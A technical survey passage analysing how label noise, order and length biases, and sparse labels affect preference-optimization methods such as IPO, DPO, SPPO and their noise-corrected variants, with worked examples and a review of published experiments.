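Flip rates probably differ between prompts, since some questions are harder to judge. The result then applies to each prompt separately. A prompt with ε = 0.05 behaves as if β were 1.1 times its nominal value, and one with ε = 0.4 as if β were five times its nominal value. No single change to β corrects this for every prompt. The effect is not obviously bad, though, because the policy stays closest to the reference on the prompts where the labels are least reliable.

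Self-play with estimated win rates follows the same pattern. Suppose a preference model learns from labels flipped with probability ε and reproduces their frequencies exactly, so that it outputs ε + (1 − 2ε)p when the true win rate is p. Every win margin is then multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which reduces the effective step size of an exact SPPO round from η to η(1 − 2ε). The fixed points don't change, because a win rate of one half remains one half. Online IPO keeps a fixed reference policy, so label noise moves its equilibrium to the one for regularization strength β/(1 − 2ε).

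### Two definitions of noise tolerance

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, propose a noise-robust method called ROPO and prove that IPO "is not noise-tolerant". This sounds incompatible with the result above, but their counterexample is a special case of it. They take a dataset with a single pair of responses, in which the first response always wins. Without flips, IPO's minimizer sets the gap to 1/(2β). With flips, it sets the gap to

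$$\frac{1}{2\beta}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}=\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the gap falls from 5 to 3.

Liang and colleagues call a method noise-tolerant if flips leave its minimizer unchanged. IPO fails this definition because flips shrink its gap from 5 to 3. In earlier research on classifiers, *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the classifiers trained with and without noise make equally many mistakes on clean data. Identical minimizers are sufficient for this but not necessary, as *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) also notes. Manwani and Sastry prove that the squared loss meets the weaker definition for linear classifiers under uniform flips. The noisy solution is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so every prediction keeps its sign. IPO is also tolerant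 in this sense, because it still ranks the same response higher in every pair.

The strict definition is more relevant to a developer when β is fixed, because a policy's probabilities depend on the size of the gap, whereas a classifier uses only its sign. But if the developer tunes β by evaluating the trained model on reliable data, uniform flips do no harm in the limit of unlimited data, because the tuning compensates for the factor 1 − 2ε. Liang and colleagues choose β on clean labels and reuse it at every flip rate, so their experiments test IPO at a β that is effectively up to five times too high.

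Strict tolerance has a price of its own. A loss ℓ(z) is called symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. Here z measures how far the policy favours the recorded winner. With flips, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K,$$

which has the same minimizer as ℓ(z) itself. The squared loss is not symmetric. Writing IPO's loss as (1 − z)² with z = 2βh, the same calculation gives (1 − 2ε)(1 − z)² + 2ε(1 + z²). Flips thus add a penalty on large gaps, which is another way to see why they act like a larger β.

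ROPO adds a symmetric loss, σ(−βh), to the DPO loss. Liang and colleagues prove that the symmetric part has the same minimizer at every flip rate below one half, and that this minimizer implies a preference probability of 1 whenever the true probability exceeds one half. So B's 73% preference over C leads to the same infinite gap as A's 98% preference. The symmetric part resists flips because its minimizer depends only on the direction of a preference. IPO's minimizer also depends on the strength, and flips make preferences look weaker. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it gives softer preferences, but the combined loss is no longer strictly noise-tolerant.

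Nishimori and colleagues also claim that classification-calibrated losses, a broad class that includes the squared loss, produce scores in the correct order. These losses get the sign of the score difference right when they can fit each pair separately. But one set of response scores cannot always fit every pair, and then the claim can fail even without noise. In the section on IPO, for instance, a fit with uniform sampling put B above A although most judges preferred A. Sigmoid-type losses avoid this problem because widely spaced scores in the right order come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss on all pairs at once.

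### Correcting the target for a known flip rate

If a developer knows ε, the labels can be corrected on average. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for DPO by combining the loss for the recorded order with the loss for the reverse order. Write L for the first and L′ for the second. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the flips, it equals the loss that clean labels would have given. They add that the same formula works for IPO. Carrying this out (a step they leave to the reader) gives

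$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2-\varepsilon\big(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

where h is now the gap of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. The corrected target is 1/(2β) divided by 1 − 2ε. At β = 0.275 and ε = 0.2, it is 3.03 instead of 1.82.

For IPO, correcting for label noise at rate ε gives the same gradients as lowering β to β(1 − 2ε), so a developer who tunes β gains nothing from tuning ε as well. A wrong guess for ε also does little damage. Correcting for ε = 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2 shrinks every gap to 75% of its intended size but keeps the order right.

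Label smoothing, another common response to noise, shrinks the gaps further. It gives weight 1 − ε to the recorded order and ε to the reverse order, which multiplies IPO's target by 1 − 2ε. Label flips at rate ε already shrink the gaps by the same factor, so the two together reduce them to 36% of their clean size at ε = 0.2. Smoothing may still help with limited data, but it does not recover the clean minimizer.

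The corrected target is right on average but noisier. With clean labels, the target for a pair has variance p(1 − p)/β². Flips and the correction together raise this by

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

the same amount for every pair. At ε = 0.2 the increase is about 0.44/β². The variance for B against C grows from 0.20/β² to 0.64/β², and for A against C from 0.018/β² to 0.46/β². Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance of their loss stays bounded, but they do so before dividing by 1 − 2ε, and after the division it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The extra variance matters only when each pair has few labels.

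In practice, developers rarely know ε. Liang and colleagues compared the judgments of people, two language models and the original labels on a summarization dataset. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpret as a noise level of roughly 25% to 45%. But the rate at which two judges disagree differs from the rate at which either flips labels. If both flip a common true label independently at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 76% then implies ε ≈ 0.14, and 57% implies ε ≈ 0.31. Both estimates still count real differences of taste as errors, whereas IPO fits such differences as part of the preference probability.

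### Errors that depend on presentation order

Judges may make more mistakes when the better response comes second. Nishimori and colleagues model this with two error rates. The judge errs at rate ε₁ when the first response is better and at rate ε₂ when the second is better. If the first response is better in a share π of the comparisons, their result says that this noise is equivalent to uniform flips at the rate

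$$\bar\varepsilon=\pi\,\varepsilon_1+(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2.$$

Because h(y, y′) = −h(y′, y), swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. We can therefore imagine doing this to a random half of the pairs after labelling. In the shuffled data, the better response comes first half the time, and the two error rates combine into a single flip rate. For example, if the better response was equally likely to be first or second before shuffling, and the error rates are 0.1 and 0.3, the flip rate is 0.2. IPO then gives the win-rate tilt with strength β/0.6.

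The formula gives the correct average rate, but flips are uniform only if the rate is also the same for every pair. That is true if the judge saw the responses in random order. It fails if, for example, the dataset always lists one model's responses first. Suppose that model is better in 80% of the comparisons, and the judge makes no errors on those but errs on half of the rest. The formula gives ε̄ = 0.1, but all the errors fall on pairs where the other model gave the better response. The labels for those pairs are no better than coin tosses, and the errors favour the style of the model listed first.

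Nishimori and colleagues motivate their analysis with such a case, an annotator who systematically favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's. Their result covers this case only if the preference is unrelated to the responses themselves. Shuffling the records after labelling cannot help, because the errors are already in the labels. The developer has to randomize the order of the two responses before the judge sees them, or show the judge each pair in both orders.

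### Errors that favour particular responses

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes label noise to annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback. A careless annotator who guesses at random produces uniform flips, but most of the other causes could easily produce errors that depend on the content of the responses.

In the simplest case, a response's win rate has an error b(y). This multiplies the response's weight in the win-rate tilt by e^{b(y)/β}, just as an error in a reward score would in the reward tilt. In the example at β = 0.275, overestimating C's win rate by 0.2 multiplies its weight by e^{0.73} ≈ 2.07, enough to move it ahead of B. Self-play compounds an error that stays the same across rounds, and after T exact rounds of SPPO, the error's direct contribution to the final policy is a factor of e^{Tηb(y)}.

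Binary labels can produce such an error without any explicit win rates. Suppose a judge picks the longer response in a share δ of comparisons, regardless of quality, and judges properly in the rest. Let ℓ(y) be the share of responses from μ that are shorter than y, with ties counted as half. The win rate that IPO fits is then

$$\tilde w(y)=(1-\delta)\,w(y)+\delta\,\ell(y).$$

The first term shrinks the true win rates, as uniform flips do, and the second favors longer responses. Response C is the longest and A the shortest. The table compares this judge with one who tosses a coin in the same share of comparisons, which is equivalent to uniform flips at ε = δ/2. Both rows use δ = 0.4 and β = 0.275.

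| Judge's behaviour in 40% of comparisons | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Picks the longer response | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The second judge makes C more likely than B, and lowering β does not correct this. If the developer assumes uniform flips at ε = 0.2 and lowers β to 0.165, the first row returns to the clean policy of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, but in the second row C goes from 1.14 to 1.24 times as likely as B.

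The error rate can also vary from pair to pair without consistently favouring one side. Nishimori and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory, noting that judges are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. Each pair's average target then shrinks by its own factor, 1 − 2ε(y, y′), so the win rates no longer shrink in proportion.

Label noise can even change the ranking of responses when flip rates differ between comparisons. Suppose A is a technical answer that judges find hard to check, so that 45% of the labels on its comparisons are flipped, while the labels for B against C are correct. Most judges would still choose A over B and over C. But A's win rate falls from 0.81 to 0.53, while B's rises from 0.43 to 0.56, so IPO ranks B first. This happens once the flip rate on A's comparisons exceeds about 42%. Manwani and Sastry likewise show with a counterexample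 that the squared loss can lose its noise tolerance in classification when flip rates vary between examples.

### Why flips distort reward scores

The squared loss in IPO passes uniform flips through as a change of scale because it fits preference probabilities, and flips act linearly on those. Bradley-Terry rewards correspond to log-odds, and flips act on log-odds unevenly. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that, for a pair considered alone, noise moves DPO's optimal reward difference from the log-odds of the true preference probability to the log-odds of the observed one. With uniform flips, a true difference u becomes

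$$\tilde u=\log\frac{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(u)}{1-\varepsilon-(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(u)}.$$

Flipping labels with probability ε multiplies small reward differences by about 1 − 2ε and shrinks large ones much more, because the observed preference probability cannot exceed 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, no difference can appear larger than log 4 ≈ 1.39. One benefit of this limit is that DPO's optimal gap stays finite even when one response always wins.

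The next table applies this to the three-response example at ε = 0.2. Its last column, calculated for the example, gives the maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fit when all three pairs are equally common.

| Pair | True reward difference | Observed preference probability | Observed log-odds | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0.772 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.639 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
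| A over C | 4 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 1.50 |

No set of rewards matches the observed log-odds, because the values for A–B and B–C, 1.22 and 0.57, add up to 1.79, while the value for A–C is 1.32. The preferences satisfied Bradley-Terry exactly before the labels were flipped, but now violate it. In the best-fitting rewards, the A–B difference is 35% of its true value and the B–C difference is 45%. At β = 2, the resulting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.29 and 0.23, compared with 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 under the true rewards.

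Lowering β can't fully undo the distortion. Setting it to about 0.71 restores the correct ratio between A and B, but makes B 1.88 times as likely as C, when the correct ratio is 1.65. With noisy labels, the fit also depends on which pairs are compared. If the data never compare A with C, the fitted difference between them is 1.79 instead of 1.50. With clean labels, the difference would be 4 whether or not the data included that pair.

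A reward model trained on flipped labels passes these differences on to any policy that fits its scores. The flips don't change the order of the responses in this example. In general, when all pairs are equally common, the order follows the observed win rates, and uniform flips keep those rates in the same order.

The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues is more useful for Bradley-Terry rewards than for IPO, because changing β can't have the same effect on Bradley-Terry rewards. With the right ε, it recovers the true differences of 3, 1 and 4. Chowdhury and colleagues propose applying it to reward models as well as to DPO. But it is sensitive to errors in ε when some preferences are nearly unanimous. If the true flip rate is 0.20 and the developer assumes 0.21, the corrected log-odds for A over C are 6.6 instead of 4. If the assumed rate is above about 0.211, the corrected probability exceeds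 one, and the loss for that pair has no minimum. Assuming 0.21 instead of 0.20 would make IPO's gaps 3% too large.

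## How noisy targets move the policy when each pair has few labels

A squared loss can average out noise in its targets only if it has several targets to average, and preference datasets rarely provide them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregated choice. They add that one rater's choice is not evidence of a unanimous preference. For a flexible policy, though, the IPO loss treats a single rater's choice the same as a unanimous preference.

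### Fitting every label

If each pair has one label, no response appears in two pairs, and the policy can set every log-ratio gap separately, IPO's loss is zero when each recorded winner has a gap of 1/(2β) over the loser. This gap is the same whether 51% or 99% of judges would have picked that winner. With unlimited labels, it would be 0.01/β at 51% and 0.49/β at 99%. The gap from a single label is therefore about right for the 99% pair, but for the 51% pair it is fifty times too large and has the wrong sign 49% of the time.

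Fisch and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to practice than it looks, because a typical example has one or a few annotations and the policy may have billions of parameters. Azar and colleagues point out that a few labels can easily make a true preference of 0.8 look like certainty. At that rate, three labels would all favour the better response 51% of the time.

For a pair with a true preference of 0.7, the mean target is 0.2/β. One label gives a target of 0.5/β with probability 0.7 and −0.5/β with probability 0.3, so its standard deviation is 0.46/β, more than twice the mean. Averaging five labels reduces the standard deviation to 0.2/β, which is still as large as the mean.

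This scatter moves the policy further from the reference and makes the better response less likely on average. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. The intended gap of 2 gives the better response a probability of 0.88. Fitting one label gives it either 0.993 or 0.007, for an average of 0.70, and about doubles the KL divergence from the reference, from 0.33 to 0.65. With five averaged labels, the average probability rises to 0.77.

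A larger β helps, but no single value suits every pair. If we multiply the single-label target by a factor c, the expected squared distance from the intended gap is

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\frac{c^2}{4}-2c\Big(p-\frac12\Big)^2+\Big(p-\frac12\Big)^2\right],$$

which is smallest at c = (2p − 1)². That is 0.16 for a preference of 0.7 and 0.96 for a preference of 0.99. The first pair would need a β about six times as large, while the second needs almost no change.

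### Averaging across prompts

A real network cannot set each gap separately, because the same weights produce all of them. Log-linear policies also share weights in this way. With a uniform reference, their IPO solution is the linear regression solution from the section on IPO, θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**1**/(2β), where each row of X holds the winner's features minus the loser's. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* notes that this solution's stability depends on the rank of X, since the inverse exists only if X has as many linearly independent rows as there are parameters.

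Suppose a policy has one feature, which records whether a response cites a source. Ten prompts each have one labelled pair in which only one response has a citation, and the judge prefers that response in seven of the ten pairs. X has seven entries of +1 and three of −1, so XᵀX = 10 and Xᵀ**1** = 4. The solution is θ̂ = 0.2/β, which equals the mean target for a preference of 0.7, even though each pair has only one label. If each prompt has its own parameter instead, the fitted gap is again 1/(2β) in favour of each recorded winner.

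If the mean targets are linear in the features and every label is equally noisy, the variance of the fitted gaps, averaged over the training pairs, is d/n times the variance of a single label, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of pairs. When d reaches n, fitting no longer reduces the label noise. Beyond that point, infinitely many parameter vectors fit every label, and the one chosen depends on the optimizer and when training stops.

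This also affects how to spend a labelling budget. In the citation example, one label on each of ten prompts would give the same θ̂ as ten labels on one prompt, and would cover more prompts. Repeated labels help most for pairs that the model would otherwise memorize.

### Variance and bias of the possible targets

The table compares targets in units of 1/β. The first three rows are for a pair with a true preference of 0.7, and the last is for a response with a true win rate of 0.7. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the correct value of 0.20.

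| Target | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Majority choice of five judges | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Average of five labels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Estimated win rate, K = 5 | 0.16 | at most 0.18 | at most 0.19 |

The second row applies when a dataset publishes only the aggregated choice. A majority vote of five judges picks the better response 84% of the time, so it makes fewer errors than a single judge, but it also exaggerates the preference. Adding more pairs does not remove this bias, because IPO would converge to the win rates that majority votes of five would produce.

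The win-rate row assumes a correct preference model. The row's mean is too low because SPPO includes each response's comparison with itself, and its scatter is smaller if the model gives graded probabilities. Any error in the preference model adds to the bias.

A reward score is on a different scale. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of 0.7 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85, so the target is 0.85/β. If the reward model is deterministic, this target doesn't vary for a given pair. But the reward model was trained on a finite set of labels, and it would have different errors if it had been trained on another set.

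The reward model can pool labels across prompts before the policy is trained on any target. Its finite scores also regularize the policy, an effect Azar and colleagues attribute to the reward model underfitting labels of 0 and 1. Log-odds computed directly from a few votes lack this regularization and can be infinite. If five judges each prefer one response with probability 0.7, their votes are unanimous, and the log-odds infinite, 17% of the time.

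### Small bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO and DPO on bandit problems with no prompt and only three responses. The policy had one parameter per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine records drawn with replacement. They repeated each run with ten random seeds, and the results hardly varied between seeds.

The first dataset has one record for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO converged to always answering A at every β tested, while IPO kept a spread of responses when β was large. In IPO's exact solution, the log-probabilities of A and B differ by 1/(3β), as do those of B and C. This gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

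IPO avoids the extreme policy here, but it does not recover preference strengths that the labels don't contain. If we draw one label per pair from the preference probabilities in the running example, we get this dataset 68% of the time. At β = 0.275, IPO then fits a gap of 1.21 for both A over B and B over C, whereas with unlimited labels it would fit 1.40 and 0.60. Another 25% of the time, only the label for B and C is reversed, and IPO gives C a probability of 0.21 and B a probability of 0.06.

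In a second experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins to zero at every β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. They expect such responses to be common, because a small dataset from a huge space of responses will contain many that appear once and lose. However, the dataset they print contains only A over B and B over A, and C never appears. Neither loss depends on C's parameter, and both are smallest when A and B are equally likely, so this dataset cannot produce the reported result. A dataset of A over B and B over C would fit the description.

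The last experiment has four responses and preferences that no ranking can represent. The first response beats the second with probability 0.99. The second beats the third, the third beats the first, and the fourth beats each of the others, all with probability 0.75. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 preference, which is very large in log-odds.

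IPO's choice is what the theory predicts. Against a uniform opponent the four win rates are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so the win-rate tilt gives the fourth response a probability of 0.78. DPO's choice is harder to explain. If both responses are independent draws from μ, setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every response y,

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y,y')\big)=w(y).$$

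The left side is the same increasing function of the log-ratio of y for every response y. DPO therefore orders the log-ratios by win rate, as IPO does, and with unlimited data it should also select the fourth response. Even the average log-odds are higher for the fourth, at 0.82 against 0.60. The reported difference must have come from something else, perhaps an unbalanced sample of comparisons or incomplete training, so it is not good evidence that the two losses differ on which response is best.

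### Why a consistent comparison shrinks IPO's gaps

Fisch and colleagues found a more surprising property of IPO. Start with two records, A over B and B over C. IPO fits both exactly, with T = 1/(2β) as the gap for each, so A is 2T above C. Now add the record A over C, which agrees with the other two. By symmetry, the two neighbouring gaps remain equal. Call their common value g. The loss is

$$2(g-T)^2+(2g-T)^2,$$

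and setting its derivative, 4(g − T) + 4(2g − T), to zero gives g = 2T/3. The gap between A and C falls from 2T to 4T/3, although the new record says that A is better.

Their Proposition 7 covers a ranking of n responses. The gap between the top and bottom responses is (n − 1)T when only neighbours in the ranking have records, and 2(n − 1)T/n when every pair has one record. For ten responses, the extra records reduce the gap from 9T to 1.8T.

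They regard this as a weakness because seeing A beat C should make us more confident that A is better, but the smaller gap is what IPO aims for. With all three records, A has a win rate of 2.5/3 and C has 0.5/3, counting half a win for each response against itself. The difference of 2/3, divided by β, is 4T/3. Two win rates cannot differ by more than 1, so no gap in a win-rate tilt can exceed 1/β, or 2T. The 9T gap in the ten-response chain exceeds this limit because the data are incomplete, and adding the missing records brings IPO back to its target.

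The objection still partly holds when data are scarce. IPO uses each label as a target for the size of the gap between two responses. For an isolated pair, the fitted gap is 1/(2β) after either one win or a hundred unanimous wins, so agreement between labels cannot make the fit more confident. If some prompts have comparisons only between neighbouring responses and others have comparisons between all pairs, the same β also regularizes the two groups differently.

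Fisch and colleagues solved the three-response problem with pessimistic DPO, which adds a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss. The third record did not visibly change the probabilities across a grid of settings. Reward distillation is also unaffected, because its targets never conflict.

### Targets from vote counts

A dataset that records how many people preferred each response supports a finer target than a winner and a loser. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, start from a Beta(c, c) prior over the preference probability, which is symmetric because neither response is favoured in advance. After v₁ votes for the first response and v₂ for the second, the posterior mean is

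$$\hat p=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}.$$

This is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error under the prior. Putting it into IPO's two-sided loss, in place of a certain win, changes the target for the log-ratio gap from 1/(2β) to (2p̂ − 1)/(2β). The resulting method is called VIPO. At c = 1 and β = 0.1, the targets are:

| Votes | Estimated preference | VIPO target | IPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
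| 101 to 9 | 0.91 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 14 to 9 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 15 to 14 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 5 |

The prior reduces variance but adds bias. With five votes and a true preference of 0.7, it reduces the typical error from 0.20/β to 0.16/β. With a true preference of 0.99, it increases the error from 0.04/β to 0.14/β, because it pulls nearly unanimous votes too far towards one half. If every pair has one vote, p̂ is always 2/3 and VIPO divides every target by three. Tripling β would do the same, so the method needs vote counts that differ between pairs to do more than rescale the targets.

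The main dataset in these experiments, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), uses Reddit comment scores (upvotes minus downvotes plus one) rather than direct votes between two comments. Scores of 101 and 9 do not mean that 110 people compared the two comments. Earlier or more visible comments probably collect more votes whatever their quality, and the formula treats all those votes as evidence about the pair.

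Cho and colleagues trained two models on SHP and measured win rates against the starting model, with and without a correction for length. VIPO scored higher than IPO in seven of eight comparisons. Without the correction, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 3.9 percentage points, and the reported standard deviation of each score was about 1.5 to 2.3 points. Both methods used β = 0.1, so VIPO's smaller targets also meant stronger regularization. Without a run of IPO at a higher β, we can't tell how much of the gain came from using the votes.

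### Soft labels as targets or as weights

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, call any estimate of the preference probability a soft label. It can be the average of several binary labels or the probability that an AI rater assigns to one answer. They compare two ways of using it. Conservative IPO (cIPO) has the target (2p̂ − 1)/(2β), as VIPO does but without the prior. Their own method, geometric IPO (GIPO), keeps the hard target and weights the error:

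$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The weight comes from replacing the winner's probability with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^p̂ π(y₂)^{1−p̂}, and replacing the loser's probability with the same average but with the exponents swapped. This multiplies the log-ratio gap by 2p̂ − 1. Multiplying the target by the same factor, as cIPO does, allows the factor to be taken outside the square.

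If a policy can fit every pair separately, GIPO's weights do not change the minimizer unless p̂ is exactly one half, so a 55% preference produces the same gap as a 95% preference. The weights matter when pairs conflict or training stops early. In the citation example, suppose one pair favours the citation with p̂ = 0.9 and another opposes it with p̂ = 0.6. The fitted θ is zero under ordinary IPO, 0.15/β under cIPO and 0.44/β under GIPO, which gives the weaker label little weight and does not shrink the stronger label's target.

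(The papers on VIPO and GIPO both print the gap as a reward difference that already includes a factor of β. Read literally, this would make the hard target for the log-ratio gap 1/(2β²), which is 50 instead of 5 at β = 0.1. The formulas here use the log-ratio gap of Azar and colleagues.)

Furuta and colleagues obtained soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L model, averaging its probabilities over both presentation orders, and trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on six datasets. In comparisons with PaLM 2-L's own responses, GIPO had a higher win rate than cIPO and IPO on all six. On conversations about harmlessness, GIPO won 87%, cIPO 82% and IPO 80%. But cIPO, whose target is the closest of the three to the true preference margin, beat IPO on only two datasets.

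They attribute the result to a difference between fitting preferences accurately and generating good text. They always generated the most likely next token, which rewards a policy for putting its highest probability on a good response, even if its probabilities are too extreme. The scale of the targets may also matter, since cIPO's are smaller at a given β. In any case, the experiment provides little evidence about label noise, because the binary labels came from rounding the same AI probabilities, which removed information about preference strength but added no random errors. The AI rater that supplied the labels also judged the results.

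### Targets from quality margins

Quality ratings are a third source of graded targets. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) convert the difference m between two responses' ratings to a preference probability, σ(γm), where γ sets how strongly a one-point difference favors the higher-rated response. At γ = 0.5, a margin of one point gives 0.62 and a margin of three gives 0.82. They tune γ on validation data.

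Their method, MMPO, fits these probabilities with cross-entropy, the loss behind DPO, and not with a squared loss. For one pair, the loss is smallest when σ(βh) = σ(γm), so that

$$h=\frac{\gamma\,m}{\beta}.$$

MMPO's target is the one reward distillation would use if the reward were γ times the rating, so the minimizer is a reward tilt. Using the same probabilities in IPO's squared loss would limit every target to 1/(2β). At γ = 0.5, raising the margin from three points to nine triples MMPO's target but raises the squared-loss target only from 0.32/β to 0.49/β.

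Cho and colleagues get nearly the same rule for AI ratings. They treat 2^rating as a vote count, which gives a preference of about σ(0.69m) when ratings are high.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GPT-4's ratings, and their method scored slightly higher than DPO on the chat benchmark MT-bench, 7.53 to 7.40 out of 10. IPO scored 6.50 on the same data, below the starting model's 6.84. With SHP's Reddit scores, their method's lead over DPO was larger, 7.23 to 6.49, and DPO also finished below the starting model. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so treating every recorded winner as certain does more harm. Their SHP sample was also spread evenly over score differences, so it included many close pairs, for which a hard label exaggerates the preference most.

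## Fine-tuning experiments with corrupted or biased preference labels

Nobody knows how noisy Reddit scores are or in which direction they err, so training on them cannot show how a method handles a particular kind of error. Several groups have therefore corrupted preference data in known ways and measured the effect on training. Most flip labels at random, but Fisch and colleagues biased the comparisons towards shorter or longer responses.

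### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts with human preferences. They first trained a reward model on these preferences and treated it as an oracle, using it to relabel every pair and later to score the trained policies. The oracle therefore defines the correct answer, so the results measure agreement with the oracle rather than with people. The oracle preferred the longer summary (at least 10% more tokens) in 61% of pairs.

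From the relabelled data they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary was preferred in 20% of pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. The oracle supplied all the labels, so the bias comes from the selection of pairs, which makes length look like a better or worse sign of quality than it is. They compared six methods, all starting from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. DPO, IPO and pessimistic DPO learned directly from the labels. Distilled DPO used one reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs, pessimistic distilled DPO added the KL penalty, and ensemble DPO kept the penalty but used five reward models.

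All six methods ended above the starting model at every level of bias. The sets that favoured short summaries were harder because the oracle tends to score longer ones higher. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation scored highest, again significantly above DPO and IPO. The paper claims no significant difference at 60%, which is almost the natural rate.

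A badly chosen β is unlikely to explain why IPO did worse than distillation, because Fisch and colleagues tried seven values for each method, from 0.01 to 25 for IPO, and picked the best one separately at each level of bias. The best β was higher when longer summaries won less often, so staying closer to the starting model helped when the data were misleading. IPO's worse results despite this tuning are consistent with the earlier calculation for a judge who favours long responses, where no value of β restored the clean policy.

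The error bars reflect only the uncertainty from using a finite sample of test summaries. Results varied little across random seeds in pilot runs, but checking this extensively was too expensive, so the ranking of methods with similar scores could change if someone repeated the training.

The gains on undistorted data were much smaller. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dialogues, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for plain distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while plain distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

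### How a reward model trained on biased pairs can help

A reward model can help despite learning from the same distorted pairs, partly because this kind of selection removes less information than it appears to. Suppose we group pairs that the model treats as similar, and that the selection was random apart from which summary won. Reducing the longer summary's overall win rate from 61% to 20% cuts its odds of winning from 1.56 to 0.25, a factor of about 6.3, and the factor is the same in every group. Where the longer summary used to win 90% of the time, it still wins 59%. In log-odds, the selection subtracts 1.83 from every pair, which leaves the differences between groups intact. A Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore learn roughly the right effect of quality, along with an unwarranted penalty on length.

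But DPO also fits log-odds, so this cannot be why distillation beat it. A more likely reason is that the reward scores preserve the strength of each preference, whereas DPO and IPO use hard labels. Over 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, the policy sees each pair about five times, with the same hard label each time under DPO and IPO. The reward models also started from PaLM-2-XS, so the policy did not have a larger teacher.

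The result for pessimistic DPO is consistent with this. Its penalty limited the drift from the reference policy and the fall in the probability of the training responses, but the method had no advantage over those that used reward scores, so regularization alone does not seem to be enough. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores helped because they were graded or because a separate reward model generalizes better to new pairs. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier work in support of the second explanation. Training IPO on preference probabilities from the same reward model would help to distinguish between them.

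The ensemble's success depended on knowing in advance that the bias concerned length. Fisch and colleagues trained its five members on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. They then recorded which member's scores the policy matched best on each training example. When the training set favoured short summaries, the best match was often a member trained to favour long ones, and vice versa.

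To build such an ensemble, a developer has to suspect a length bias, be able to measure length, and have enough counterexamples. If the longer summary wins only 6,000 of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model doesn't require the developer to identify the bias, but it brought no gain. The designed ensemble also did worse than plain distillation on the sets that strongly favoured long summaries, so it is not a safe default for a developer who doesn't know the direction of the bias.

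### Random flips with IPO, DPO and corrected DPO

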